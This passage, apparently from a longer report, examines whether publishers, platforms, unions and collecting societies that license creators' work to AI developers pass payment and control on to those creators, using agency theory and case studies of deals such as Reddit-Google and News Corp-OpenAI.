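# Do intermediaries capture the mechanisms meant to give individuals a say over AI?

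## Why a say over AI passes through intermediaries, and what capture means

AI developers, the companies that train and sell systems such as chatbots and image generators, depend on other people's work at nearly every stage. The models learn from books, news articles, photographs, forum posts and program code. Paid workers then compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and developers use those marks to train it further. Some developers also ask members of the public how a model should behave. Very few of these people deal with a developer directly. Publishers sign agreements for their authors, unions for their members and platforms for their users, while survey firms or the developer's own staff collect the public's opinions. Each of these is an intermediary, meaning a person, organisation or technical system that stands between individuals and an AI developer and acts, or claims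 to act, on the individuals' behalf.

People may want two kinds of say from an intermediary. The first is over whether a developer may use their work or data, on what terms and at what price. They usually exercise it through a licence, which permits use on stated terms, usually for a fee. The second is over how the finished model behaves, such as what it refuses to do or how it handles a disputed political question. They exercise this through consultations, votes and ratings. A person can have either without the other. For example, a novelist may be paid for the use of a book but have no influence on the model's answers.

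Both kinds of say pass along the same chain, from individual to representative to developer to model, and a different party has discretion at each link. The individual gives the representative a mandate, meaning authority to decide certain things, or the representative simply assumes one. The representative then makes a deal with the developer or gives it a summary of opinions, and the developer decides what to do to the model. Real chains are often longer. An author's rights, for example, may pass through an agent and a publisher before reaching a developer. The representative and the developer at least negotiate payment as opposing parties, but the developer often runs consultations on the model's behaviour itself, picking the participants, writing the questions and choosing which answers to act on.

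### Why people do not bargain alone

Suppose a developer would pay $100 million for works by ten million people, or $10 each. To buy from them individually, the developer would have to find each person, check that they own the work, agree on terms and send the money, and almost any contract costs more than $10 in somebody's time. An individual also gains no bargaining power by threatening to refuse, because leaving out one person's forum posts barely changes the model. These figures are made up, and the argument does not hold for everybody. A newspaper with a large archive or a hospital with rare scans is worth negotiating with separately.

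Valuable material is awkward to sell too, for a reason Kenneth Arrow gave for inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Economists call this the information paradox. Arrow added that any single buyer can copy the information at little cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Property rights in the use of the information would remove the paradox if sellers could keep them after showing it, but Arrow expected such rights to be a partial barrier at best, because it is hard to separate one item of information from similar ones. A buyer who has to guess may assume the average value for information of that type.

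Much of this applies to training data. Anything on the open web is already visible, so a developer can copy it before negotiating. Copyright gives a novelist more protection than Arrow's inventor had without a patent, but it covers only the wording, not facts or ideas. Buying at the average suggests flat rates per book or article, which underpay unusual work. However, Arrow's analysis doesn't simply favor sellers. He held that when copying costs nothing, the most efficient use of existing information is to give it to everyone free, but free distribution leaves nobody a reason to produce more.

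An intermediary can ease several of these difficulties at once. It can vouch for a whole catalogue, negotiate one contract in place of thousands, watch for copying and pay for a lawsuit. It can also make a threat to withhold material credible, which is why *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) urges researchers, journalists and creative workers to bargain over training rights together. However, this arrangement also gives somebody control of the pooled rights.

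### Three ways a channel can fail

Capture occurs when an intermediary meant to serve individuals comes to serve itself or the other side at their expense. For example, an association would be captured if its managers accepted a low fee from a developer and a consulting contract for themselves. Capture is different from exclusion, in which an intermediary serves its members but leaves out many of the people affected, as when a union wins terms for staff writers but nothing for the freelancers who wrote half the archive. It is also different from powerlessness, in which an intermediary stays loyal to its members but cannot make data holders or AI developers do anything.

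These failures can look identical from outside, because in each one somebody receives little money and the model does not change. But their remedies conflict. Electing a new board does not help a powerless association, and giving a captured association legal authority to bind its members leaves those members worse off. To tell the failures apart, it helps to ask who gets the money, who can refuse, who sees the terms, and who can leave.

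The money question needs figures for every link, since the publisher may keep a generous payment from the developer. The refusal question is whether an author can keep a book out of a deal that the publisher signs, and whether the publisher's own refusal stops the developer from using the book anyway. If the developer can still use it, the channel is powerless however well its officers behave. Secret terms make the other questions hard to answer, because members cannot object to a fee they have never seen. Exit means that people can leave an intermediary and take their work, data or rights with them. The possibility of leaving disciplines the intermediary, but it counts for little if people cannot take these with them. Withdrawing a book also does little about a model that a developer has already trained on it.

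The same questions about money, refusal, terms and leaving apply, with some adjustment, to mechanisms that give people a say over how a model behaves. The question about money is who pays for the consultation. The question about refusal is whether the participants' verdict can stop or change anything, and the question about terms is what steps staff follow to turn answers into training. The question about leaving is the hardest to adapt, because a person who quits a consultation is still affected by the model.

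### Following the money

For payments, a short formula separates the parts of the problem:

R = G(1 − f)s

A developer makes a gross payment G. The intermediary that arranged the deal keeps a fraction f as its fee. Individuals receive a contractual share s of the remainder, and the rest goes to other rights holders, typically a publisher or a platform. The pass-through is the share of G that reaches the people whose work or data the developer used. It equals R/G, or (1 − f)s, where R is the total that reaches individuals.

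In a hypothetical deal worth $1,000,000, a 20% fee leaves $800,000. Individuals receive 25% of that, or $200,000, so the pass-through is 20% of the deal's value. If 10,000 people divide the money equally, each gets $20.

A cheque as small as $20 is not proof of capture. Even with no fee and all the money going to individuals, each person would get only $100, because the number of people and the size of G limit the payment. In this example, authors would gain more from doubling the individual share to 50%, which raises each person's payment to $40, than from halving the fee to 10%, which raises it to $22.50.

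A low pass-through does not by itself show capture. A publisher may have paid advances, edited the books and absorbed the losses on those that failed, and its authors may have knowingly agreed to a 75% share. A high pass-through can also hide capture, because an intermediary that passes on everything may have accepted a poor G in return for some favour from the developer.

### What theory leads one to expect of representatives

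Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 definition, reproduced in Bocconi FinTech Lab's *Agency Theory*, describes an agency relationship as a contract in which principals engage an agent to perform a service for them and give it some decision-making authority. What economists call the principal-agent problem arises when the agent's interests differ from the principals' and the principals cannot see everything the agent does. Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, divide the available controls by timing. Principals can screen candidates and write a contract beforehand, and ultimately decline to hire, or they can monitor the agent and demand reports afterwards, and ultimately end the relationship. Many people in the AI chain have neither kind of control. For example, a user whose platform licenses old posts did not choose the platform as a bargaining agent,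 and may learn of the deal from the news. One would expect agents to drift furthest from their principals' interests where both controls are missing, and to drift further with each link in a long chain.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps explain why the principals don't band together to keep watch. In it, Mancur Olson argued that a shared interest doesn't give the members of a large group sufficient reason to act on it. A member will pay the entire cost of obtaining a gain for the group if their own share of the gain is larger than that cost. Suppose that $50,000 in legal fees would win $1,000,000. If five publishers split the gain equally, each gets $200,000, so any one of them would come out ahead by paying the whole bill. If 10,000 writers split it, each gets $100, and nobody will spend $50,000 for that. The writers could cover the bill with $5 each, but every writer gets the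 $100 whether or not they contribute, and their own $5 will not decide the outcome. Small groups whose members each have a large stake therefore often defeat large groups whose members each have a small one.

Olson argued that the large groups that do organise rely on compulsion or on what he called selective incentives, benefits that go only to members, and that their lobbying is a by-product of an organisation that exists for another purpose. By this logic, a union that already negotiates wages or a body that already pays out royalties should be negotiating with AI developers long before any new association of people whose data the developers used. It also follows that membership is weak evidence of what members want done about AI, since they joined for other reasons.

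The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected that empirical findings go against the claim that larger groups do worse, which makes sense if larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Olson also expected unequal groups to do better, since a member with a big enough stake will fund the effort while the others benefit for free. A million writers who include a few dozen best-selling authors may well find someone to fund a lawsuit, while a million forum users whose stakes are all tiny probably will not.

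Once an organisation exists, a different danger is that its officials come to control its members. Robert Michels described this in *Political Parties*, a study of European socialist parties and unions first published in 1911. He called organisation "the weapon of the weak" but concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a negotiator needed written authority signed by every member before opening wage talks, and any member could inspect the accounts. Such rules work only on a small scale. As business grows more complicated, members hand it to salaried officials, who acquire knowledge that the members lack and become hard to replace. Those officials can then control members by threatening to resign. In May 1906, Michels reported, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned in a dispute with their own rank and file over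 the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three.

AI licensing fits this mechanism well, since few members can judge what a clause on retraining is worth. But Michels picked his own cases, and part of his argument simply asserts that the masses are incompetent. His argument about time and expertise is stronger. He also granted that education makes members better at controlling their leaders, which offers some hope to associations of writers or programmers. Sociologists later tested his law in a printers' union.

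Michels explains how leaders come to serve themselves. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the usual starting point for explaining how they come to serve the party they bargain with. It argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The mechanism is close to Olson's. If a policy costs each member of the public very little, it isn't worth their time to find out about it, let alone fight it, while the industry that gains will reward officials who help. In the $1,000,000 deal, a concession that costs each of the 10,000 people $5 is worth $50,000 to the developer, but $5 is too little for anyone to give up an afternoon to oppose it.

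Stigler's own tests gave mixed support. In the early 1930s, state weight limits on trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways ran long hauls and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In his tests on occupational licensing, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he admitted the results were not robust. According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket, his famous line claims too much. It is better read as a tendency that depends on who rewards the officials, and Stigler thought preaching to them was useless unless those rewards changed. If the same holds in the AI chain, an intermediary that depends on developers' fees or goodwill will lean towards developers.

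Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler thought industries usually got regulation designed for their benefit from the start, whereas capture implies that a body was meant to serve someone else. A consultation that an AI developer designs for its own purposes is therefore not captured in this sense if it was never meant to serve its participants.

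All of this assumes that we can recognise faithful service, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin showed in 1967 why that is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four senses of representation she distinguished. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives get their authority and how the represented can hold them to account. Descriptive representation means resembling the represented, symbolic representation means being accepted by them as standing for them, and substantive representation means acting in their interest. A union with elected officers may satisfy the formalistic sense and still serve its members badly. A consultation with a perfect demographic sample satisfies the descriptive sense, but nobody may have authorised its participants, and they may have no way to make the developer listen.

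Pitkin also declined to say whether representatives should be delegates, who follow instructions, or trustees, who follow their own judgement. She held that they must be free to act, but that there must be "no serious persistent conflict" between them and the people they represent (quoted in Andeweg and Thomassen). Representatives who go against those people's wishes owe them an explanation. So a union is not captured merely because it signs a licence its members dislike, but it becomes suspect if this keeps happening and its officers cannot explain why the deals serve the members. A weakness of this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Pitkin never adequately specified how to identify people's real interests.

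That gap is tolerable where the question is money, since most people would rather have more of it. It is much wider for a model's values, on which many people have no settled view until someone asks. Andeweg and Thomassen object to the principal-agent model because it assumes that voters arrive with clear preferences, when politicians often put forward their own views and seek approval for them. They asked Dutch members of parliament in 2001, and voters in 2002 and 2003, whether it was more important to win support for a party's views or to translate citizens' views into policy. Among those who gave an answer, 67% of the members and between 15% and 24% of voters chose winning support. A developer that asks the public to comment on a draft set of rules is likewise seeking approval for its own views, though the people commenting may well believe that it is there to turn their views into rules.

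## Licences that publishers and platforms sign for other people's work

In a direct licence, a company that controls a large body of work signs a contract with an AI developer. News publishers, academic presses, record labels and online forums have all done this. The people who wrote the articles, songs and posts usually don't sign that contract. Their rights depend on an earlier agreement they accepted when they took a job, sold a book or opened an account, often before anyone was selling text to AI developers.

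### Where the right to license comes from

Staff have the weakest claim. In the United States and Britain, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write for the job, so a newspaper can license its reporters' articles without asking them. Reporters get part of the fee only if the employer offers it or a union wins it, as happened at Le Monde in France.

Book authors usually keep their copyright and grant the publisher a list of rights, with an agreed split of the income from each. Older contracts rarely mention AI training, so a publisher that wants to sell that right must either interpret a general clause broadly or go back to the author. Researchers often have less to bargain with, because many journals require them to hand over the copyright or an exclusive licence before publication. Freelance contracts vary the most. One writer may have sold a newspaper a single use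 of an article, while another signed away all rights for the same fee.

Websites get their rights from terms of service. Reddit, a forum site, relies on posts by unpaid users and on volunteer moderators. Under the user agreement that Reddit (2024) filed with California's attorney general, which applies outside the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, users keep ownership of their posts but grant the company a "royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable" licence. Because Reddit can sublicense, it can sell access to Google. Because the licence is royalty-free, the individuals' contractual share, *s* in the pass-through formula, is zero. And because it is perpetual and irrevocable, people who quit the site cannot withdraw their old posts from the licence. They can still license the same posts elsewhere, though a developer seems unlikely to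 buy one person's comments.

Reddit licensed its content to Google in February 2024. Its terms did not mention training AI models until a revision that took effect that September, and Reddit described the new sentence to California as an example of what the licence users grant it covers. If that is right, people who joined earlier had agreed to AI training under terms that did not mention it. According to *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), an entry on a website that annotates terms of service, the sentence was still in the terms in May 2026. Another clause bars moderators from making agreements with outside parties on behalf of their subreddits unless Reddit approves in writing. A subreddit therefore cannot appoint its moderators to negotiate with an AI developer without that approval, even if every member wants them to.

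### What the developer buys, and who hears about it

Under its contract with News Corp, OpenAI receives current and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, The Times, The Australian and other titles. It may display them in answers and use them to improve its products, according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). The deal also covers training, as the Minnesota Star Tribune's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp* reported. The two companies would not discuss the price or the length, but The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In their joint announcement, the companies promised that News Corp would share its journalistic expertise, but did not mention paying journalists.

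Journalists have mostly learned of such deals from the news. TIME's union complained in the NewsGuild of New York's *TIME UNION DEEPLY CONCERNED ABOUT DEALS WITH OPENAI AND FOX VERIFY* (2024) that it had found out from press coverage that OpenAI would get the magazine's archive. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Business Insider's union had to ask management for details of a contract that the parent company, Axel Springer, had signed. At News Corp, the union for Dow Jones staff called for a town hall meeting, and the NewsGuild's *UFCW workers go on strike, News Corp in bed with AI* (2024) described the deal as "cloaked in secrecy". More than a year later, the NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, wrote in its *In France, AI profits go to reporters* that US companies were still refusing to give basic details when the union raised revenue sharing in contract talks. Unions have an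 obvious interest in making this complaint, but the companies' refusal to discuss terms with reporters supports it.

### How many deals pay the creators

In *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025, revised August 2026), Oderinwale and Kazlauskas tried to count how often the money from AI training data deals reaches the people who made the material. They gathered deals made between 2020 and 2025 from company announcements, financial filings and press reports, and recorded each deal's price, whether it was exclusive and whether the original creators got anything. They found that 7 of 24 "major deals" pay the original creators, and concluded that the other 17 "reward only intermediaries".

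The figure of seven matches their list, but the conclusion about the other 17 doesn't. They mark only nine of those deals with a plain "no". Of the remaining eight, they mark three as unclear, one as partial, one as variable and two as not applicable. The eighth, the settlement between book authors and the developer Anthropic, does pay authors. Of the 16 deals with a plain answer, 7 (44%) pay creators.

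A deal counts as "major" simply by being on the list. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas set no minimum size, and they include music tracks that sold for as little as €0.30 each. They also include items that are not licences, such as free collections of web pages and Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A diagram in the same paper covers 78 deals, and they don't explain how they got from 78 to 24. They call their picture of the market incomplete but representative. Public sources cannot establish that it is representative, because companies with embarrassing terms have the most reason to keep them private.

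Counting deals also gives a $5 million deal the same weight as a $250 million one. The deals on the list that pay creators are mostly small where the total is known, such as $10 million for a catalogue of songs and about $5 million for unpublished videos. The exception is Mercor, with about $450 million in annual revenue, but it hires experts to produce new material, so its payments are closer to wages than to licence fees. Creators probably do worse from licences in dollar terms than the count suggests.

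Both researchers work for a company with a stake in the finding. Kazlauskas is the co-founder and chief executive of Open Data Labs, which created the data network Vana, according to CoinDesk's conference profile *Anna Kazlauskas*. People who upload their data to Vana receive part-ownership of the models trained on it, according to MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*. Vana describes Open Data Labs as selling data services to organisations that build AI. A finding that existing intermediaries keep the money helps to promote a new one, so the list is worth checking row by row. The paper prints it in full, and the rows are more cautious than the sentence that summarises them.

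### Six deals compared

| Deal | Reported price | Creators' share | Creators' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | None | None beyond accepting the terms of service |
| News Corp and OpenAI | Possibly over $250 million across five years | None announced | None announced |
| Wiley and several AI companies | $23 million | Disputed | No opt-out |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | About $10 million | Unclear | None announced |
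| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Half | Authors opt in |
| Warner Music and Suno | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Promised for voices, likenesses and compositions |

News Corp owns HarperCollins, but its agreement with OpenAI covers only its news titles. When HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft later in 2024, it let each author decide whether to take part. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the terms as $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher, with limits on how much of a book's text the model may reproduce. An author who agreed therefore received $2,500, less any agent's commission. News Corp announced no similar choice or payment for its journalists, probably because they had no rights in their work that it needed, whereas the book authors did.

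Authors asked to opt in could accept or decline but not negotiate, because HarperCollins had already settled the price and the buyer. A flat fee also pays the same for a book that took a decade to research as for a quick guide. Declining keeps a book out of this licence, but it cannot stop a developer from using a copy obtained elsewhere.

Academic publishers gave authors less control. Wiley said in 2024 that authors could not opt out and that it would pay them whatever their contracts provided. This seems to conflict with Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who answer "no" for Wiley on whether authors are paid, although a journal article may earn its author nothing because journals seldom pay royalties. They mark Taylor & Francis as unclear.

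Record labels have made the broadest promises. In November 2025, Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Suno, which generates songs from written prompts, and granted it a licence. Warner announced that artists and songwriters would control whether and how new AI-generated music uses their names, images, voices and compositions. This control applies to what the system produces. Labels commonly own the recordings, so a singer may be able to refuse an imitation of her voice while her label licenses her albums for training. Christian Peukert, who studies the economics of copyright, noted in ProMarket that Universal and Sony have announced licences with the song generator Udio and with Spotify. None of these labels has published what its artists will earn.

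### Testing the publishers' defence

Publishers have a reasonable case for keeping the licence fee. They financed the work and paid wages to many of the people who produced it, and no developer would have negotiated with each of those people separately.

The point about financing is strong for staff journalists. Their employer paid for salaries, editors and libel lawyers whether or not an article earned anything, and reporters kept their wages in a bad year. But employers and staff agreed on most of those wages before anyone was buying archives for AI, so neither had licence income in mind. Publishers also spend very little to earn this income. Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business and now tracks AI deals, calls it "gravy, highly profitable" in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Kelly estimates that the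 roughly $50 million a year OpenAI pays News Corp could exceed the profit of most of the company's publications.

Staff would benefit without a formal share if publishers spent the licence money on more journalism. The early signs at News Corp were poor, as layoffs at its Wall Street Journal continued a week after the OpenAI announcement even though the company's profits had risen (Michigan Public, *'Wall Street Journal' layoffs continue, despite lucrative AI deal and record profits*, 2024). Two years later, News Corp reported its most profitable June quarter ever, and extra licensing revenue helped its news division (AdNews, *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'*, 2026). These results don't show where the licence money went, since much of the company's growth came from property listings and book publishing. Other publishers may need the fees to make up for the readers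 they are losing. Quartz (2026) cites estimates that USA Today's US search traffic from Google fell by almost half in the year to June 2026, and Business Insider's by more than 85%. Publishers are justified in taking a large share because they finance the work, but that doesn't explain why staff should get nothing, when Le Monde pays its journalists 25% and still signs deals.

The point about wages does not apply to freelances, who have no salary, paid leave or severance. What they are owed depends on which rights they sold. If a freelance sold one use of an article, the newspaper may have no right to license it to a developer. If the freelance sold all rights, the newspaper has the same legal position as with staff work, but it took on much less of the risk. Freelances may be left out even where a union agreement gives staff a share of the revenue, because the NewsGuild raises revenue sharing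 in talks about its members' employment contracts.

Payments to freelancers are also the best evidence against the claim that paying individuals is impractical. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record developers buying unpublished footage from video creators at $1 to $4 a minute, so ten hours would bring in $600 to $2,400. Independent musicians have received €0.30 to €2 a track. These sums are small, and companies or platforms typically gather the material and arrange the sale. The cost of dealing with thousands of people is therefore a good reason to use an intermediary, but it hardly justifies letting the intermediary keep all the money.

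Academic publishers have the weakest claim to have financed the work. Universities and research funders pay for most of the research and writing, and other academics usually review it for free. The publisher contributes editing, distribution and a journal's reputation, which deserve payment. It should also be able to reach its authors, since it corresponds with each of them before publication. Some researchers would happily let a developer train on their papers for free so that more people benefit from the findings, but publishers could learn that by asking them. Textbook authors have more at stake, since they earn royalties on sales that an AI system might replace.

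The argument from practicality is strongest for forum users. If 100 million people shared Google's $60 million equally, each would get 60 cents a year, and paying them would probably cost more than that. Reddit also provides the site for free, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat as an implicit exchange of services for data. But an exchange normally lets people weigh what they give against what they get, and someone who posted advice on Reddit in 2015 could hardly have taken AI training into account. Reddit can reasonably decline to send each user such a small sum, but it should still ask permission, which could be as simple as a switch in the account settings, and put some of the money into things that users choose together.

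"Capture" describes some of these cases better than others, because it requires an intermediary that was meant to serve the individuals. Reddit never undertook to bargain for its users, and a newspaper hires reporters to produce news, not to look after their copyrights. Both are better described as owners of rights who sell them. A book publisher is closer to a representative, since its contract commits it to sell certain rights for the author's benefit as well as its own. That makes the academic presses the most troubling of the six cases. Authors gave them rights so that other researchers could read the work, and the presses sold those rights for another purpose without letting the authors opt out.

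### The market in late 2026

Developers are increasingly paying for material to use in answers. A developer that trains a model on an archive has little need to go back to the seller afterwards. In retrieval, the AI system looks up articles when a user asks a question and writes its answer from them, so the developer needs fresh material every day. Kelly's list now has 99 deals. The Media Copilot reports that the vast majority of new deals in 2024 included training, and that by September 2026 training was the main emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real decline may be smaller than it looks.

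Recent contracts fit the trend. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the British newspaper group Reach signed a deal with Amazon that pays according to use, and that News Corp agreed to let Meta use its content in AI products for up to $50 million a year. Other publishers want customers as well as money. For example, Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets users request a quote from a local business.

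This change could help or hurt individual creators. Payment by use could produce a record of which articles a system drew on, and a publisher could use it to pay the people who wrote them. The value of a button that brings in subscribers is much harder to divide among reporters. Google's first AI deals with publishers, which it announced in December 2025, do not mention licensing and build on existing commercial partnerships, according to Tobitt. So a staff agreement that promises a percentage of "AI licensing revenue" might not cover that money. Some deals may also never become public. A newsletter by White (2026), in *Pay Us for Our Content*, lists a November report that the Belgian publisher Mediahuis had secretly agreed a €40 million deal with Google.

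Smaller sellers are still mostly outside this market. Peukert argues that only the largest owners can negotiate directly with developers, because they have the lawyers and enough material to matter, while independent journalists, artists and small forums get left out. Kelly sees a similar divide among publishers. Small ones mainly want AI systems to mention them, and medium-sized ones have neither the legal budget of the big groups nor much to gain from exposure.

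Reddit shows that a seller has more bargaining power when a developer needs a constant supply. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit had contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, 404 Media reported. By September 2025 it was asking Google for a better deal that would also steer people to its forums, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Its existing long-term contracts, mainly content licences, were expected to bring in $118.9 million in 2026 but only $24.8 million in 2027, according to *Revenue* (2026), a note to Reddit's accounts.

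Reddit's shares fell 9% in a day in July 2026 after news broke that its managers had discussed cutting off Google's access for AI training. Licensing had brought in $39 million in the first quarter, about 6% of revenue, Quartz reported, but the managers worried that Google's AI answers keep people from visiting other sites. Reddit then announced a trial that would show its pages only to people who log in, partly to stop AI companies from scraping them, according to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*. Reddit can threaten to withhold all its users' posts, which no user could do alone, but its managers decide whether to do so and the users have no vote.

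## Collecting societies and content marketplaces

A novelist or a local newspaper has far less content to withhold from an AI developer than Reddit does. Small copyright owners have traditionally joined collecting societies, which license the rights of many creators or publishers together and distribute the fees. French songwriters founded one in 1851 to collect fees from venues that performed their songs, and writers' societies later collected fees for photocopying. Since about 2024, start-ups and large technology companies have also opened content marketplaces, where AI developers pay for each page or answer instead of negotiating a contract with every publisher.

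### From mandate to payment

Before a society can license anything, its members must give it a mandate to handle particular uses of their work, usually minor ones that nobody would negotiate one at a time, such as a teacher photocopying a chapter. The society then sets a tariff, for example a yearly fee per pupil, and sells a blanket licence that lets a school copy from anything in the catalogue. It seldom knows exactly what each school copied, so it surveys a sample of licence holders and applies a distribution rule to the results to divide the fees.

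Suppose a society collects £10 million and deducts £1.5 million for its costs. If a novel accounts for 2,000 of the 10 million pages in the survey, it earns 0.02% of the remaining £8.5 million, or £1,700. An equal split with the publisher gives the novelist £850. A book that teachers copied only in schools outside the sample earns nothing that year.

In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells such licences on behalf of Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which pays publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which pays writers. For book payments, ALCS uses the CLA's surveys of how many copies people made and how many pages they copied (ALCS, 2026). ALCS says it has over 130,000 members, who own it, and puts this year's payments at £46 million. According to its *Your distribution questions answered* (2026), the September 2026 payment shared £12,427,914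 among 31,569 members, an average of about £394 each.

Writers can miss out on money because of administrative rules rather than greed. ALCS pays magazine writers only for articles they have claimed. According to its guidance in *Articles*, some publishers have moved their mandate from PLS to another licensing body, NLA Media Access, and writers can no longer claim from ALCS for those publishers' titles. A publisher can therefore end its writers' ALCS claims without asking them.

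Societies also collect for people who never joined. Australia's society receives money from abroad for non-members on the understanding that it will try to find them, according to Copyright Agency's *ALCS info sheet Feb26* (2026). A society has a weak incentive to look hard if its members get whatever remains. Under a 2014 EU directive, a society that has searched without success can treat the money as undistributable after three years, and its members' assembly then decides what to do with it. A society can therefore have a financial motive to exclude non-members, even if its officers serve its members well.

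### Following the British licence for generative AI

The three British bodies have extended this system to AI. Serena Dederding, the CLA's general counsel, told a UK Parliament committee that many creators and rights holders could not yet reach the market for AI licences. The CLA first planned a licence for the third quarter of 2025 and later moved it to 2026.

Publishers first opt in and choose which works to offer. According to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*, they also choose whether the works can be used for training a model, fine-tuning one (training it further on narrower material), or retrieval. The chosen works go into an online repository, and developers pay a fee to use them. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* reported that PLS launched the opt-in stage around the London Book Fair and that the agency was due to approach developers afterwards. That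 autumn, PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) put known AI licensing revenue since 2023 at $3.2 billion but still described collective licensing as "a possible route" for publishers. It named no developer that had bought the licence.

Authors have less control over the scheme than publishers do. It is unclear whether an author can keep out a book that the publisher has opted in. The CLA refers interested authors to ALCS and gives no split of the fees, and Wiggin says only that revenue will go back to publishers. Mondaq's early account, *UK's collective licensing initiative aims to harmonize AI and copyright law*, promised compensation for creators but gave no percentage. Existing payment totals give little guidance on the split. PLS returned £48 million to publishers in 2024–25 and ALCS paid writers £46 million in a later year, but ALCS's total includes payments for television and PLS's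 includes fees for individual permissions.

Writers seem to want a collective licence. In an ALCS survey that The Express Tribune reported, 81% supported one if it ensured compensation and transparency. A scheme that does not disclose how it splits the money has not yet met that condition.

An opt-in licence also doesn't oblige developers to buy it. They can train in the United States, where, as PLS told its publishers, a court has found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission. If developers stay away, the British scheme will have failed because it had no power to make them buy, however it divides the revenue.

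### Whether publishers may share the authors' pot

European law lets people make some copies without permission, such as photocopies or copies for private use, but requires fair compensation for rights holders. Many countries raise the money through levies on copiers and printers, and collecting societies distribute it. Belgium gave publishers half the photocopying money. Hewlett-Packard fought a levy that the Belgian society Reprobel sought on its printers, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice.

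In November 2015 the court ruled against the publishers' half. It reasoned that the compensation is for harm to holders of the reproduction right, and the EU's copyright directive did not list publishers among them. A country therefore could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation without requiring them to share some of it with the authors.

VG Wort, the German society that represents both writers and publishers, similarly paid publishers a flat share of its income, generally half. Martin Vogel, an academic author and copyright expert, sued it, and in April 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that it could not do this. A society manages money on trust for the people whose rights it holds, so a publisher could receive a share only if an author had assigned it a claim. Publishers had to return money from earlier years.

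This comes close to capture, because publishers helped govern the society that was giving them authors' money. But many German writers wanted to keep a joint society, and some let their publishers keep the repayments. As the publishers argued, a publisher may help a society negotiate and bear some of the loss from copying.

Legislators soon restored much of what publishers had lost in court. Belgium gave publishers their own remuneration right. Germany first let authors agree after publication to share their remuneration with the publisher, when they could no longer lose the book contract by refusing. The EU's 2019 copyright directive then allowed member states to entitle publishers to a share once an author had transferred or licensed rights to them. Germany did so in 2021, with at least two-thirds going to authors unless the collecting society sets another split.

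Reprobel concerned copying that needed no permission, so it does not settle the question for the British AI scheme, which sells permission. The ruling would matter more in a country that let developers train without permission and paid rights holders from a fund. Authors there would need the law to state their share, or they would again have to rely on the publisher's contract.

### Remuneration that authors cannot sign away

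A law can guarantee individuals payment even after they give up the right to refuse a use of their work. Under an EU rule from 1992, a performer who transfers the rental right in a film to its producer keeps a right to equitable remuneration and cannot waive it, though the producer decides whether to rent out the film. In the pass-through formula, such a right sets a minimum for the individuals' share *s*.

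Several researchers want payments from AI developers to reach creators. In *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, Rijo (2026) reports that licence fees under the EU's copyright rules go to rights holders, who are not necessarily the authors. The Amsterdam paper examines AI levies and residual rights as remedies. *Copyright and AI in the UK* recommends giving authors, artists and performers a share of the payments publishers and producers negotiate with AI developers.

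Music offers the best evidence on what such rules yield. When American internet radio services use the statutory licence for recordings, the law assigns 50% of the royalties to the recording's owner, 45% to the featured artists and 5% to session musicians and singers. SoundExchange, the society that collects the money, has distributed around $1 billion a year in the 2020s. It pays the artists directly, so a label cannot withhold their share to recover an advance.

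India has tried something similar. Composers and lyricists had complained for years that music companies controlled their society, the Indian Performing Right Society, and kept the royalties. A 2012 amendment to copyright law barred composers and lyricists from signing away their equal share of royalties for songs in films and recordings. The society's income later grew from about 3.1 billion rupees in 2021–22 to 5.6 billion a year later. Much of that growth came from streaming, so the amendment explains the division of royalties better than it explains the total.

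These successes depend on a record of use, such as a streaming service's log of the songs it plays. The rental right also shows that a payment can shrink when lawmakers tie it to one technology, as this one did when audiences stopped renting discs. A publisher that must give up part of its AI income may recover some of it by offering smaller advances.

### Compulsory licences

Under a compulsory licence, the law grants developers permission to use a work, and they owe a fee. This solves the problem of developers who won't buy a licence, but the owner loses the right to refuse.

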